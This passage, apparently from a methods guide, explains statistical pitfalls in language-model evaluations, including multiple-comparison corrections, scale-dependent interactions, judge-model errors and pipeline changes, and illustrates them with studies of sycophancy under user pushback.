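When a claim is about language models in general, each model is one observation, so a study that runs 1,000 items on one model has a sample size of one. Adding checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the same family helps less than adding the same number of unrelated models, because checkpoints in a family often share training data and methods. Wang found that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If the interaction effects in five checkpoints had a correlation of 0.8, the design effect would be 4.2,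 and the five would be worth about 1.2 independent models.

Zheng and colleagues handled this better by repeating their experiment on five further models from different developers and counting each model once. The average effect of discussion was positive in all five, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03, the lowest possible with five models. But these models may have learned from much of the same text, so they may not be fully independent.

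In Zhang and colleagues' study of evidence quality, two of the six models from outside the Qwen family clearly showed the interaction. Someone who had tested only the Qwen models could have concluded that language models in general lack it.

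## Multiple comparisons across conditions, models and outcomes

The invented pilot's p-value of 0.02 comes from a single test. If no interaction existed, a researcher who ran only that test would get a significant result in about 5 per cent of such pilots. Each additional effect, model or outcome that the researcher tests makes at least one false positive more likely.

A design with three two-level factors has four interactions. Three involve two factors each, and the fourth is the amount by which a two-factor interaction changes with the level of the third factor. A researcher who runs this design on 13 models, the number in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, can test 52 interactions. If none of them exists and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 0.05 significance level is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. This probability is called the family-wise error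 rate. The expected number of false positives is 2.6.

Comparing every condition with every other produces even more tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts. The 40 combinations form 780 pairs, and testing every pair would produce 39 false positives on average if all the combinations performed equally well.

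### Tests that share models or questions

Tests in the same study are rarely independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models that answered the same 400 questions, and compared all six pairs. Six independent tests would have a family-wise error rate of about 26 per cent, but the rate in 2,000 simulations was 19 per cent. The rate was lower because each model appears in three of the pairs. A model that happens to do well on the chosen questions can look better than several others at once, so false positives tend to occur together.

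Dependence between the tests concentrates false positives in fewer studies without changing their average number, which is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 per study. Simulated studies with at least one false positive had about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.1 if the tests were independent. Several significant results that involve the same model or the same questions therefore confirm one another less strongly than they seem to.

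The family-wise error rate for the 52 interactions is at most 93 per cent, because two-sided tests of normally distributed estimates give the highest rate when the estimates are independent. The rate would be lowest if all 13 models gave identical responses. Even then, the four interactions would be roughly independent in a balanced design with separate items in each cell, so the rate would still be about 19 per cent.

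### Five versions with three runs each

Small pilots often produce patterns that look too consistent to be due to chance. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a pilot that compared five versions of an AI pipeline, with three runs of each. Every run of one version scored above every run of another, and the original write-up presented this as a clear difference.

If two versions are equally good and no scores are tied, every ordering of their six runs is equally likely. One version's three runs can occupy 20 different sets of ranks, and only two of these, the top three and the bottom three, separate the versions completely. The probability of complete separation is therefore 1 in 10. Five versions form ten pairs, so noise alone produces one complete separation on average, which is the number the pilot found.

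With three runs per version, a two-sided rank test can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Correcting for all ten pairwise comparisons by requiring a p-value below 0.005 would take at least six runs per version. With five, the p-value would be 0.008 even if every run of one version scored higher than every run of the other.

### Choices made after seeing the data

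A paper can report one test and still have a high false-positive rate. Suppose half of the invented pilot's questions were about geography and half about arithmetic. A researcher who tests the interaction in the full data and in each half has about an 11.5 per cent chance of finding at least one significant result when no interaction exists.

The false-positive rate can rise even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose they look at the rates, notice that the pattern is stronger for geography and test only those questions. The false-positive rate is then 9.75 per cent, the same as for testing both halves, because they would have tested arithmetic instead if the pattern had been stronger there. The false-positive rate depends on the tests they would have run on other data, as well as the one they ran.

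Most experiments on language models leave many such choices open. The researcher could count only abandoned answers or also count expressions of doubt, keep or exclude replies that the judge marked as unclear, and use either of two judge models. Together with the three sets of questions, these choices allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71 per cent. The analyses share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only one analysis can't calculate it.

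None of this requires dishonesty, because each choice may be easy to defend. In the trivia pilot described earlier, the researchers counted unclear verdicts as abandoned answers, but they could reasonably have excluded them. Researchers can deal with the problem by choosing the analysis before seeing the data or by reporting the result of every defensible combination of choices.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

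When the researcher knows which tests belong to the family, several procedures can control false positives. Suppose the researcher ran the 2×2 experiment on eight models and tested the interaction in each. The table lists the eight p-values in order, including the original pilot's 0.02, with the threshold each has to meet.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
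|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | all three |
| 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.015 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.02 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.04 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 | none |
| 0.18 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 | none |
| 0.41 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 | none |
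| 0.76 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 | none |

The Bonferroni procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, and compares every p-value with the result. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05, no matter how the tests depend on one another. Five of the eight p-values are below 0.05, but only one meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

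Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m. If it passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.05/(m − 1), then the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first failure, and that result and all the remaining ones count as non-significant. In the example, the two smallest p-values pass and the procedure stops at 0.015.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. Suppose k of the m interactions don't exist. When the procedure reaches the first of these k, it has already tested at most m − k others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below that is at most 0.05. Every interaction that is significant under Bonferroni's procedure is also significant under Holm's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except simplicity.

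The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep this rate within 5 per cent across m tests, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. It then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. This works because, on average, at most about m × t false positives have p-values below any threshold t. If k results fall below the threshold in total, the false share is at most about m × t/k, which stays within 5 per cent when t is no greater than 0.05 × k/m.

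In the example, the fourth p-value meets its threshold and none of the later ones do, so four interactions are significant, including the pilot's. The 5 per cent limit applies to the average share of false findings among the significant results over many repetitions, not to each result individually. The weakest results on the list are the most likely to be false.

The false discovery rate suits a pilot that screens interactions for follow-up, because a false lead wastes only one replication. The family-wise error rate is a better standard when a single false positive would do harm, for example by leading a team to withdraw a system prompt.

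### The permutation maximum-statistic method

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures are stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated. The maximum-statistic method measures the correlation from the data instead. Suppose that all eight models answer the same items in all four cells, so that each item has its own difference of differences in each model. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

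- Calculate the z-score of the interaction in each model.
- For each item, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, reverse the sign of the item's difference of differences in all eight models.
- Recalculate the eight z-scores and record the largest, ignoring signs.
- Repeat the coin tosses and the calculation several thousand times.
- Take as the threshold the value that the recorded maximum exceeds in 5 per cent of the repetitions. Every original z-score beyond it is significant.

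If there is no interaction and each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing signs produces data that were just as likely to occur. Reversing an item's sign in all the models together preserves the correlation between models. For eight independent tests the threshold is about 2.7, close to Bonferroni's, but for eight identical tests it falls to 1.96, because there is only one distinct test. The method can also cover the 24 analyses in the earlier example if the researcher runs all of them on every shuffled data set.

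When each cell has its own items, randomly shuffling items across cells would remove the main effects along with the interaction, so the shuffled data would represent a model that doesn't respond to pushback at all. The Freedman-Lane method avoids this by fitting the main effects, shuffling only the residuals, and adding the fitted main effects back.

### An audit of 738 combinations

The choice between these two kinds of shuffling can matter more than the correction. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, looked for interactions between identities in how language models judge people. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes, including religion, caste and gender identity, and had models answer 82 questionnaire items about each. They then tested all 738 pairs of identities that at least 50 personas shared.

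Many earlier audits report an interaction when a model's ratings for a combination of identities lie further from a reference group than the ratings for either identity alone. Main effects can produce this pattern by themselves. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference group on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. With no interaction, adding these effects puts Muslim women √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, further than either identity alone.

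Rahul and colleagues tested this criterion on 150 synthetic data sets that contained main effects but no interactions. With shuffles that removed the main effects, the criterion flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per data set, and at least one in every data set. Uncorrected tests of 738 true null hypotheses at the 5 per cent level would produce only about 37 flags. The extra flags arise because the test detects any effect of identity, including main effects. Adjusting for the number of tests cannot make it a test of interactions.

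The researchers' own method measures how far each combination lies from the sum of its separate effects, and uses Freedman-Lane shuffles with family-wise error control. It flagged an average of 0.09 combinations per data set, so at most 9 per cent of the data sets contained a false positive. When the researchers planted real interactions, the method found 84 per cent of them, while the older criterion found 32 per cent even with the improved shuffles.

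These results are for continuous scores. When the researchers rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, the rounding created interactions, and their method falsely flagged interactions in 20 per cent of the data sets, well above its target of 5 per cent. Every published alternative they tried did so in at least 73 per cent. In 13 real models, the method flagged 3.0 per cent of combinations on average. The most prominent pairing in every model was gender identity with sexual orientation, but the direction of the interactions depended on the prompt's wording.

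### What correction costs

A stricter threshold reduces power, so a researcher needs a larger sample to find the same effect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how much larger the sample must be for 40 comparisons between models. Bonferroni's procedure raises the required z-score from 1.96 to 3.23, so for 80 per cent power the sample must grow by a factor of ((3.23 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84))², or about 2.1.

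The 40 comparisons covered every pair of five models on each of four benchmarks. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 per cent power. Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the number to 14. The power requirement is stricter than significance because it requires a z-score of 2.8 even without correction. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, this check adds no information beyond the p-value.

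The next table shows the results of the same formula for other numbers of tests, and the smallest interaction that would be significant in the invented pilot.

| Tests in the family | p-value threshold | Smallest significant interaction | Sample needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 26 points | the same |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 36 points | 1.6 times |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 43 points | 2.1 times |
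| 52 | 0.00096 | 44 points | 2.2 times |
| 738 | 0.00007 | 53 points | 3.0 times |

Increasing the number of tests from 40 to 738 raises the required sample by only about 40 per cent, so correction is practical for a study that can choose its sample size. It is much more damaging to a pilot that has already finished. Correcting for 52 tests reduces the invented pilot's power to detect a true interaction of 30 points from 62 to 15 per cent. Correction also makes significant estimates more exaggerated. If the true interaction is 10 points, an estimate that survives correction for eight tests is at least 3.6 times the true value, compared with 2.6 times for a single test.

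Arawjo measured how the procedures perform on small samples while developing evalstats, an open-source package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3 to 20 systems on 15 to 1,000 shared items. In the table, the error rate is family-wise, and power is the probability that the truly best system differs significantly from every other.

| Procedure | Error rate, yes-or-no scores | Power, yes-or-no scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
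|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano-Wolf and Westfall-Young refine the maximum-statistic method by working through the results in order, as Holm's procedure does. They use more of the permitted 5 per cent error rate than Bonferroni's or Holm's procedure, but gain only one or two points of power. Benjamini-Hochberg gains more because it controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false, rather than the family-wise error rate. Its family-wise error rate looks low in the table because the figure comes from simulations with no real differences, where every discovery is false and the two rates are equal. When some differences are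 real, its family-wise error rate can exceed 5 per cent.

The resampling methods can fail when there are few items. In Arawjo's tests on real benchmark results, Romano-Wolf had an error rate of 7.8 per cent with ten items. Arawjo recommends it only for 30 or more items, and not for yes-or-no scores if any system has fewer than five of the less common response. The simulations compared systems in pairs and did not test interactions. Interactions have larger standard errors, which would reduce the power of every procedure.

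Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix p-values that are already wrong. If the version of the pilot with five samples of each question is analysed as if all the responses were independent, the family-wise error rate across eight such tests is still about 62 per cent after Bonferroni's correction. A biased judge model has a similar effect. Arawjo found that treating a judge's scores as if they were human ratings inflates false positives, and that for several common measures of agreement the problem was worst when agreement between judge and humans was almost perfect, at around 0.80 to 0.90.

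### Which tests form a family

Researchers disagree more about which tests to include in these procedures than about the procedures themselves. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained language models to resist a user's stated opinions, and treated all 166 tests they reported as one family. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept 77 of them, with p-values up to 0.0228. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the results it keeps should be false positives, or about four of the 77, but the procedure doesn't identify which.

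They argue that the false discovery rate describes the entire set of comparisons a paper reports. The procedure is valid if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. They consider positive dependence plausible because tests of the same model share questions. But they trained each configuration only once, so the p-values account for the choice of test questions but not for how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

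A p-value of 0.02 would pass in this family of 166, although it fails Holm's test in the family of eight above. Adding tests always makes it harder for a result to pass under Bonferroni's procedure, but adding tests of large, real effects makes it easier under Benjamini-Hochberg. Suppose the pilot's 0.02 and another model's 0.04 were the only p-values below 0.05 among the eight. Neither would pass under Benjamini-Hochberg. If the researcher added 12 checks that were certain to succeed, such as whether the models follow a simple instruction, 0.02 would rank 13th of 20 and pass its new threshold of 0.0325, even though the evidence for the interaction had not changed.

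For this reason, researchers have to fix the family before anyone sees the p-values. Kotawala did so with two alternative families for ranked lists of models. For ten models, one family contains the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, and the other contains all 45 pairs. The choice of family did not change his conclusions about the ten leading models on one benchmark, because the four unresolved gaps were too small to detect even without correction.

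Opponents of routine correction object that it makes the evidence for one effect depend on unrelated questions the researcher asked. If a team splits its experiments between two papers, each result has to meet a less strict threshold, although the data are identical. Correction also increases false negatives, which are already common for interactions. Supporters reply that researchers and readers pick out the most striking result in a study, so its p-value has to be adjusted for the number of results they chose from.

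Stating the claim precisely resolves much of this disagreement. A researcher who claims that at least one of eight models shows the interaction must correct across all eight tests, because any one positive result would support the claim. Claiming that all eight models show it requires no correction, because every test has to be significant. A claim about a single model named in advance, or about the average across models, needs only the one test of that model or average.

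Jittham (2026) used the last of these arguments in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* to justify not correcting for multiple comparisons. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. When a user then disagreed with the verdict, the models called more of the reviews truthful. Jittham's main hypothesis was about all the models together, and he described the tests of individual models as exploratory.

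That is a sound reason not to correct the pooled test, if it was chosen as the main test before the results were known. Its p-value was below 0.001. The paper reports a pooled increase of 12.8 points, but the increases for the six models average 11.2. The test also treats the 1,200 judgements as independent, even though all six models judged the same 200 reviews.

The claim that five of the six models showed a significant increase is more fragile. The six p-values were 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.015, 0.029 and 0.126. Five remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but only two after Bonferroni correction. Four remain significant after Holm correction if the published values are exact, because 0.012 is just below its threshold of 0.0125. Recalculating that p-value from the published rates gives 0.0127, which would leave only two significant under Holm.

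### Hierarchical models

Counting the language models with a significant effect is a poor way to find out whether the effect differs between them. A hierarchical model estimates all the effects together. It assumes that the true effects follow a common distribution, often a normal one, and estimates its mean and standard deviation, τ, from the data. It then shrinks each estimate as described earlier, but towards this estimated mean instead of zero, so noisy estimates move the furthest.

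Jittham's six increases range from 4 to 15 points. With the standard errors implied by the published intervals, a simple hierarchical calculation gives a mean increase of about 10 points and a standard deviation between models (τ) of about 2.7 points. It also narrows the range of the six models' estimates to about 7 to 11 points. A test of whether the increases differ gives a p-value of about 0.22, so they are compatible with the same effect in every model. The one model without a significant increase, GPT-4.1, had called 92.5 per cent of the reviews truthful before the user objected, which left little room for a rise.

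The same method would suit a researcher who has estimated an interaction in each of eight models. Unlike the correction procedures, it shrinks extreme estimates. But it doesn't guarantee a particular family-wise error rate, and a handful of models gives only a rough estimate of τ. Its assumption of a normal distribution can also be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, two models had clear interactions and most of the others had estimates close to zero, which looks more like two groups than one.

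A hierarchical model uses only the results that the researcher enters. If the researcher tried several judges or outcomes and entered only the most striking result for each language model, the estimated mean would be too large, and moving the estimates towards that mean would not remove the bias.

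## Changes of scale, model or pipeline that make an interaction come and go

Sampling error and selection can make an interaction vanish even when the same experiment is run twice, but in practice the larger study rarely repeats the pilot exactly. It may use harder questions, a newer model, another judge or a corrected prompt. Each change can remove a real interaction or show that the interaction was an artifact of the pilot's method. A bigger sample doesn't protect against these changes, so researchers need other checks.

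### Percentage points and log-odds

The invented pilot measures its interaction in percentage points, while logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses log-odds. The log-odds of an outcome with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).

An interaction can be present in percentage points and absent in log-odds, or the reverse. If pushback raised a rate from 50 to 70 per cent under one prompt and from 90 to 95.5 per cent under another, the effects would be 20 and 5.5 points, an interaction of 14.5 points. But both rises multiply the odds by 2.33, from 1 to 2.33 and from 9 to 21, so each equals 0.85 in log-odds and the interaction on that scale is zero. Rises from 50 to 59 per cent and from 90 to 99 per cent are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11.

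An interaction in percentage points can therefore appear or disappear as the baseline rates change. Suppose prompt B multiplies the odds of giving way by 9 compared with prompt A, and pushback multiplies them by 2.33 under either prompt. The table applies these effects to three sets of questions that differ only in how readily the model gives way.

| Questions | Prompt A, without and with pushback | Prompt B, without and with pushback | Interaction |
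|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly held answers | 50% and 70% | 90% and 95.5% | −14.5 points |
| Moderately held answers | 18% and 34% | 66% and 82% | 0 points |
| Firmly held answers | 10% and 20.6% | 50% and 70% | +9.4 points |

A team that ran its pilot on the first set would see the interaction disappear in a replication on the second and change sign in a replication on the third, even without sampling error.

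Ceiling effects are the extreme case, because a rate that is already near 100 per cent has almost no room to rise. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how six chatbots respond to simulated users in distress, some of whom express delusional beliefs. The tests of prompts designed to make the chatbots safer left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which already scored so well that the prompts made little difference. Including those two models would have made the prompts' effect seem to depend on the model, even if the models differed only in how much room they had to improve.

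### Removable interactions

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that the probability of a correct answer in a memory test matters only as a sign of something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information. Researchers usually don't know how the probability maps onto that unobserved quantity. Loftus took one set of invented results, in which people forgot faster in one condition than in another, and applied four possible mappings. Two preserved this interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

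Loftus concluded that if all we know is that better information produces more correct answers, we can interpret an interaction only when an effect reverses, as in a crossover. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call the other interactions removable, because some order-preserving change of scale will always eliminate them. They treat ceiling and floor effects as one symptom of this wider problem, which also arises far from any limit. For example, equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time. On a 100-kilometre journey, driving at 50 instead of 40 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14.

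The invented pilot is on the border between the two types. Both prompts have a rate of 30 per cent without pushback, and rates of 35 and 65 per cent with it. Any order-preserving change of scale keeps the first two rates equal and the last two different, so it can't remove the interaction. But this depends on an exact tie between two rates that each have a standard error of 6.5 points. If the true rates without pushback were 30 and 32 per cent, a change of scale could remove the interaction, but only by making the gap between 30 and 32 as wide as the gap between 35 and 65, which few researchers would find plausible.

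In practice, it matters more whether the interaction appears on the scales that people use. In log-odds, the pilot's interaction is 1.24 with a standard error of 0.61, and the p-value is 0.04 instead of 0.02. The interaction that Awuni and colleagues found also appears on both scales. Their instruction to verify lowered the log-odds of choosing the wrong option by 1.17 when the message presented that option as a candidate and by 0.37 when the message asserted it.

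There are more than two scales to choose from. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, gives a 2×2 table in which three of the rates are 60, 30 and 80 per cent, and asks what fourth rate would mean no interaction. The answer is 50 per cent in percentage points, 40 per cent if the effects multiply the rates, 53.3 per cent in log-odds and 52.5 per cent on the probit scale, which is based on the normal curve. If the true rate were 50 per cent, a large enough study would find a significant interaction on three of the four scales.

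### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations. Mentoring cut the probability of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site staff. The effect was much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in log-odds and in relative risk reduction (76 per cent against 30).

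A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible this year should offer mentoring to staff on site. If it expects the high quitting rate on site to be temporary, the log-odds are a better guide, because they describe the effect on an underlying tendency to quit. This assumes that such a tendency exists and that a logistic curve links it to behaviour. Rohrer and Arslan report that psychologists tend to interpret the log-odds coefficient, while an editorial in a leading sociology journal told authors never to draw conclusions about interactions from it.

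For a developer choosing between prompts A and B, percentage points are the natural scale because they show how many more wrong answers users will get. Log-odds suit a researcher asking whether prompt B makes a model more sensitive to pushback in general, across easy and hard questions. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every justifiable scale. For a replication, the researcher also has to name the main scale in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results adds another comparison.

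To check whether scale explains a vanished interaction, a researcher can compare the two runs' baseline rates and calculate each run's interaction in both percentage points and log-odds. If the baselines differ and the interactions agree in log-odds but not in percentage points, the changed baseline is a better explanation than chance. Repeating the pilot exactly would not reveal this dependence on scale, because the same baselines would produce the same interaction.

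This check is weak near a ceiling. In a cell of 50 items with a true rate of 95.5 per cent, about two responses will differ from the rest, and the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.68, compared with 0.28 at 50 per cent. If all 50 responses are the same, the log-odds are infinite. Fixing this requires new data from questions with less extreme rates.

### Different models

A replication on a different model tests a different claim. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer less often after emotional objections (37.7 per cent) than after simple ones (49.7 per cent; corrected p = 0.040). Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern, switching after 52.4 per cent of emotional objections and 37.8 per cent of simple ones (corrected p = 0.001).

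This interaction is a crossover, so no change of scale can remove it. A researcher who found the emotional effect in Llama and tried to replicate it in Qwen would have found the reverse, and both results could be correct. Combining the two models would have hidden both effects, since the overall rates are 45.2 per cent for emotional objections and 43.7 per cent for simple ones.

The published tests compare objections within each model. Comparing the two odds ratios directly, treating the models as independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001. Two details weaken this evidence a little. The researchers chose the Llama comparison after seeing provisional labels, though before the final ones. Each model also faced only questions it had first answered correctly, so part of the difference could come from the questions. Repeating the comparison on questions both models answered correctly would remove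 that possibility. The result for the small Llama model also depended on the wording of the objections.

Other experiments have found reversals between models. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, gave three models 5,000 real questions from people caring for relatives with dementia, and varied the supportive role that the system prompt assigned. A judge model checked each reply against a list of risks, such as overconfidence or inattention to the carer's situation. On questions that sought only information, assigning the role of a coach raised GPT-4o-mini's average risk score from 0.055 to 0.103 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.305 to 0.144. A role based on reflective listening also raised GPT-4o-mini's score and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's.

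Part of this reversal may come from reference material that the replies with a role used and the default replies lacked. Among replies that used the material, adding the coaching role raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 0.087 to 0.103, but still cut Llama's by almost half, from 0.273. The evidence that coaching reduces risk in Llama is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases risk in GPT-4o-mini.

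Models from the same developer can also differ. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was more likely to advise distressed users to seek help if they were delusional, while Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to. The largest drop they highlight was in OLMo-3-7B, which gave this advice in 37.2 per cent of its replies to users who talked about harm, but in only 8.3 per cent if those users were also delusional. The study's main statistical model estimates a single interaction between delusion and severity of distress for all six chatbots, so it averages over chatbots that respond in opposite ways.

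A researcher can check whether a change of model explains a failed replication by running the original and new models on the same items in the same pipeline, then testing the difference between their interactions. If the original model still shows the interaction on new items and the new model doesn't, the pilot's finding was real but applies to fewer models than it seemed to.

That test needs a lot of data. If each model is tested on separate items with the same precision as the invented pilot, the difference between the two interactions has a standard error of 13.2 × √2 ≈ 18.7 points. If the estimated interaction were 30 points in one model and zero in the other, the p-value for the difference would still be 0.11. Any failed replication can easily be attributed to a difference between models, and small studies can rarely confirm that explanation or rule it out.

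### A judge whose errors differ by condition

Suppose a judge correctly recognises a proportion s of the responses in which the model gives way, and wrongly flags a proportion f of the others. If the true rate in a cell is p, the judge will report:

Observed rate = f + (s − f) × p

If s and f are the same in all four cells, the observed interaction is the true one multiplied by (s − f). For example, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would reduce a 30-point interaction to 24 points. A judge whose s and f don't vary across cells can shrink an interaction measured in percentage points but can't create one.

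A judge whose errors differ by condition can create an interaction or hide one. Suppose pushback raises the true rate from 30 to 35 per cent under both prompts, so there is no interaction. If the judge's only error is to flag 20 per cent of the firm replies under prompt B with pushback, it will report 48 per cent in that cell and an interaction of 13 points. Now suppose the true rates are those of the invented pilot, and the judge detects only 55 per cent of the cases in that cell. It will report about 36 per cent instead of 65, and almost the whole interaction will disappear.

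Simple scoring rules can distort comparisons. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes a rule that marked a reply correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" counted as correct when the answer was Mars. The rule's estimate of how often the model gave way was about 18 points lower than a judge model's for Qwen and 24 points lower for Llama. This 6-point difference in error would distort any comparison between the two models. Within one model, the rule would probably also understate the effect of pushback, because a model is more likely to mention the answer it is rejecting when a user has just challenged that answer.

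Aquilina and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. In the main analysis, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking judged whether each reply advised the user to seek help. One prompt made the chatbot first assess whether the user was delusional and then write itself advice on how to respond. The interaction was how much more this prompt helped with delusional users than with others. Its odds ratio was 1.65 (p = 0.098) in the main analysis. When Llama-3.3-70B judged the same conversations, it was 2.30 (p = 0.001).

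The two estimates are fairly close, although the change looks dramatic because the p-value crossed 0.05. In log-odds they are 0.50 and 0.83, and the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.25. Another interaction changed more between judges. In the first judge's ratings, delusional beliefs greatly reduced the chatbots' advice to seek help when users talked about harm, compared with their effect in mild distress (odds ratio 0.39). In the second judge's ratings, the odds ratio was 0.72, so the interaction was only about a third as large in log-odds. Both results were significant, so comparing significance alone would miss this larger disagreement.

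This happened even though both judges agreed well with human annotators overall. On whether a reply advised the user to seek help, they scored 0.82 and 0.86 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. A single agreement score can't show whether the errors are concentrated in one condition. The judges may also have treated some chatbots differently, since the first judge was closely related to one of the chatbots in the study and the second was itself another of them.

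Grading the saved responses from both runs with both judges tests whether the change of judge made the difference. If the interaction appears in both runs under one judge and in neither under the other, the judge is the likely cause. Human readers who don't know the condition can then label a sample from every cell to show which judge is right. With 50 responses per cell in which the model did not give way, a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent has a standard error of 4 points, so the sample can reveal a large difference between cells but not a small one. In the pushback study, generating the conversations took hours of computing, while re-grading them took a few minutes and about 1,000 calls per model.

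### Changes in the pipeline

The interaction is a difference of differences, so it stays the same if a change adds the same number of points to every cell, or to prompt B both with and without pushback. A change that affects only one cell shifts the interaction by the same amount. Correcting an ambiguous sentence that appears only in prompt B's pushback condition could therefore remove a 30-point interaction by itself.

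Researchers can trace such causes by changing one thing at a time. They can measure the effect of a prompt correction by running the old and new versions on the same items, and test numerical precision the same way. If the changed verdicts are spread evenly across the cells, the change in precision has mostly added noise, but if they cluster in one cell, it may explain the interaction.

The quickest way to test the program that reads the judge's verdicts is to look for impossible totals. In the pushback pilot, the faulty program reported 190 correct verdicts, 10 retractions and no incorrect answers. An error affecting only one cell would be harder to notice, so the totals need checking cell by cell.

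When another model plays the user, the test items can differ between conditions. Aquilina and colleagues point out that their simulated users reacted to each reply, so conversations that began the same way diverged once the chatbots received different prompts. A difference between conditions then reflects both the prompt and the conversation it led to. Replaying fixed conversation histories would separate the two. The delusional users' messages were also about 7 to 10 words longer than the others. Adjusting for message length and vocabulary weakened the interaction between delusion and severity, changing its odds ratio from 0.39 to 0.53. The interaction remained significant, but part of it depended on wording.

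The company that runs a model can change it without warning. A model's name may point to a new version a month later, and researchers who didn't record a dated version can't tell which one they tested. To help detect changes, researchers can run a fixed set of prompts with greedy decoding at the start of every session. Some answers will change even when the model and software haven't, but if the questions are similar to those Zhang and colleagues used, a rate far above the 1.4 per cent they found for single-letter answers would suggest that the model or the software had changed.

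The main effect can also help identify a change, because the pilot estimated it more precisely than the interaction. Suppose the invented pilot found a main effect of pushback of 20 points, and a replication with 300 items per cell found one of 2 points. The difference would have a p-value of about 0.01, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. The researcher should then look for a change in the pipeline before drawing any conclusion about the interaction.

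### Re-running the pilot's exact items

The most general check is to rerun the pilot's items in the new pipeline. If the interaction clearly shrinks under greedy decoding, something other than the choice of items has changed.

With random sampling, the test is less precise. If half of the variance in the invented pilot comes from randomness in the responses (r = 0.5), the difference between the interactions from two runs of the same items, with one sample per item, has a standard error of 13.2 points. Taking ten samples per item in the second run reduces this only to 9.8 points, because the randomness in the original run remains. A fall from 30 to 15 points would therefore be compatible with no change. Selection makes a fall even more likely, because a striking pilot result is probably due in part to chance in the responses as well as in the choice of questions.

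If the interaction returns on the old items but not on new ones, the pipeline is probably not the cause. The pilot's items may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the new items may come from a different population. Comparing the two sets' topics, difficulty and baseline rates can help distinguish these explanations. Finding the interaction again on the old items is not a replication, because the rerun repeats whatever was unusual about those items.

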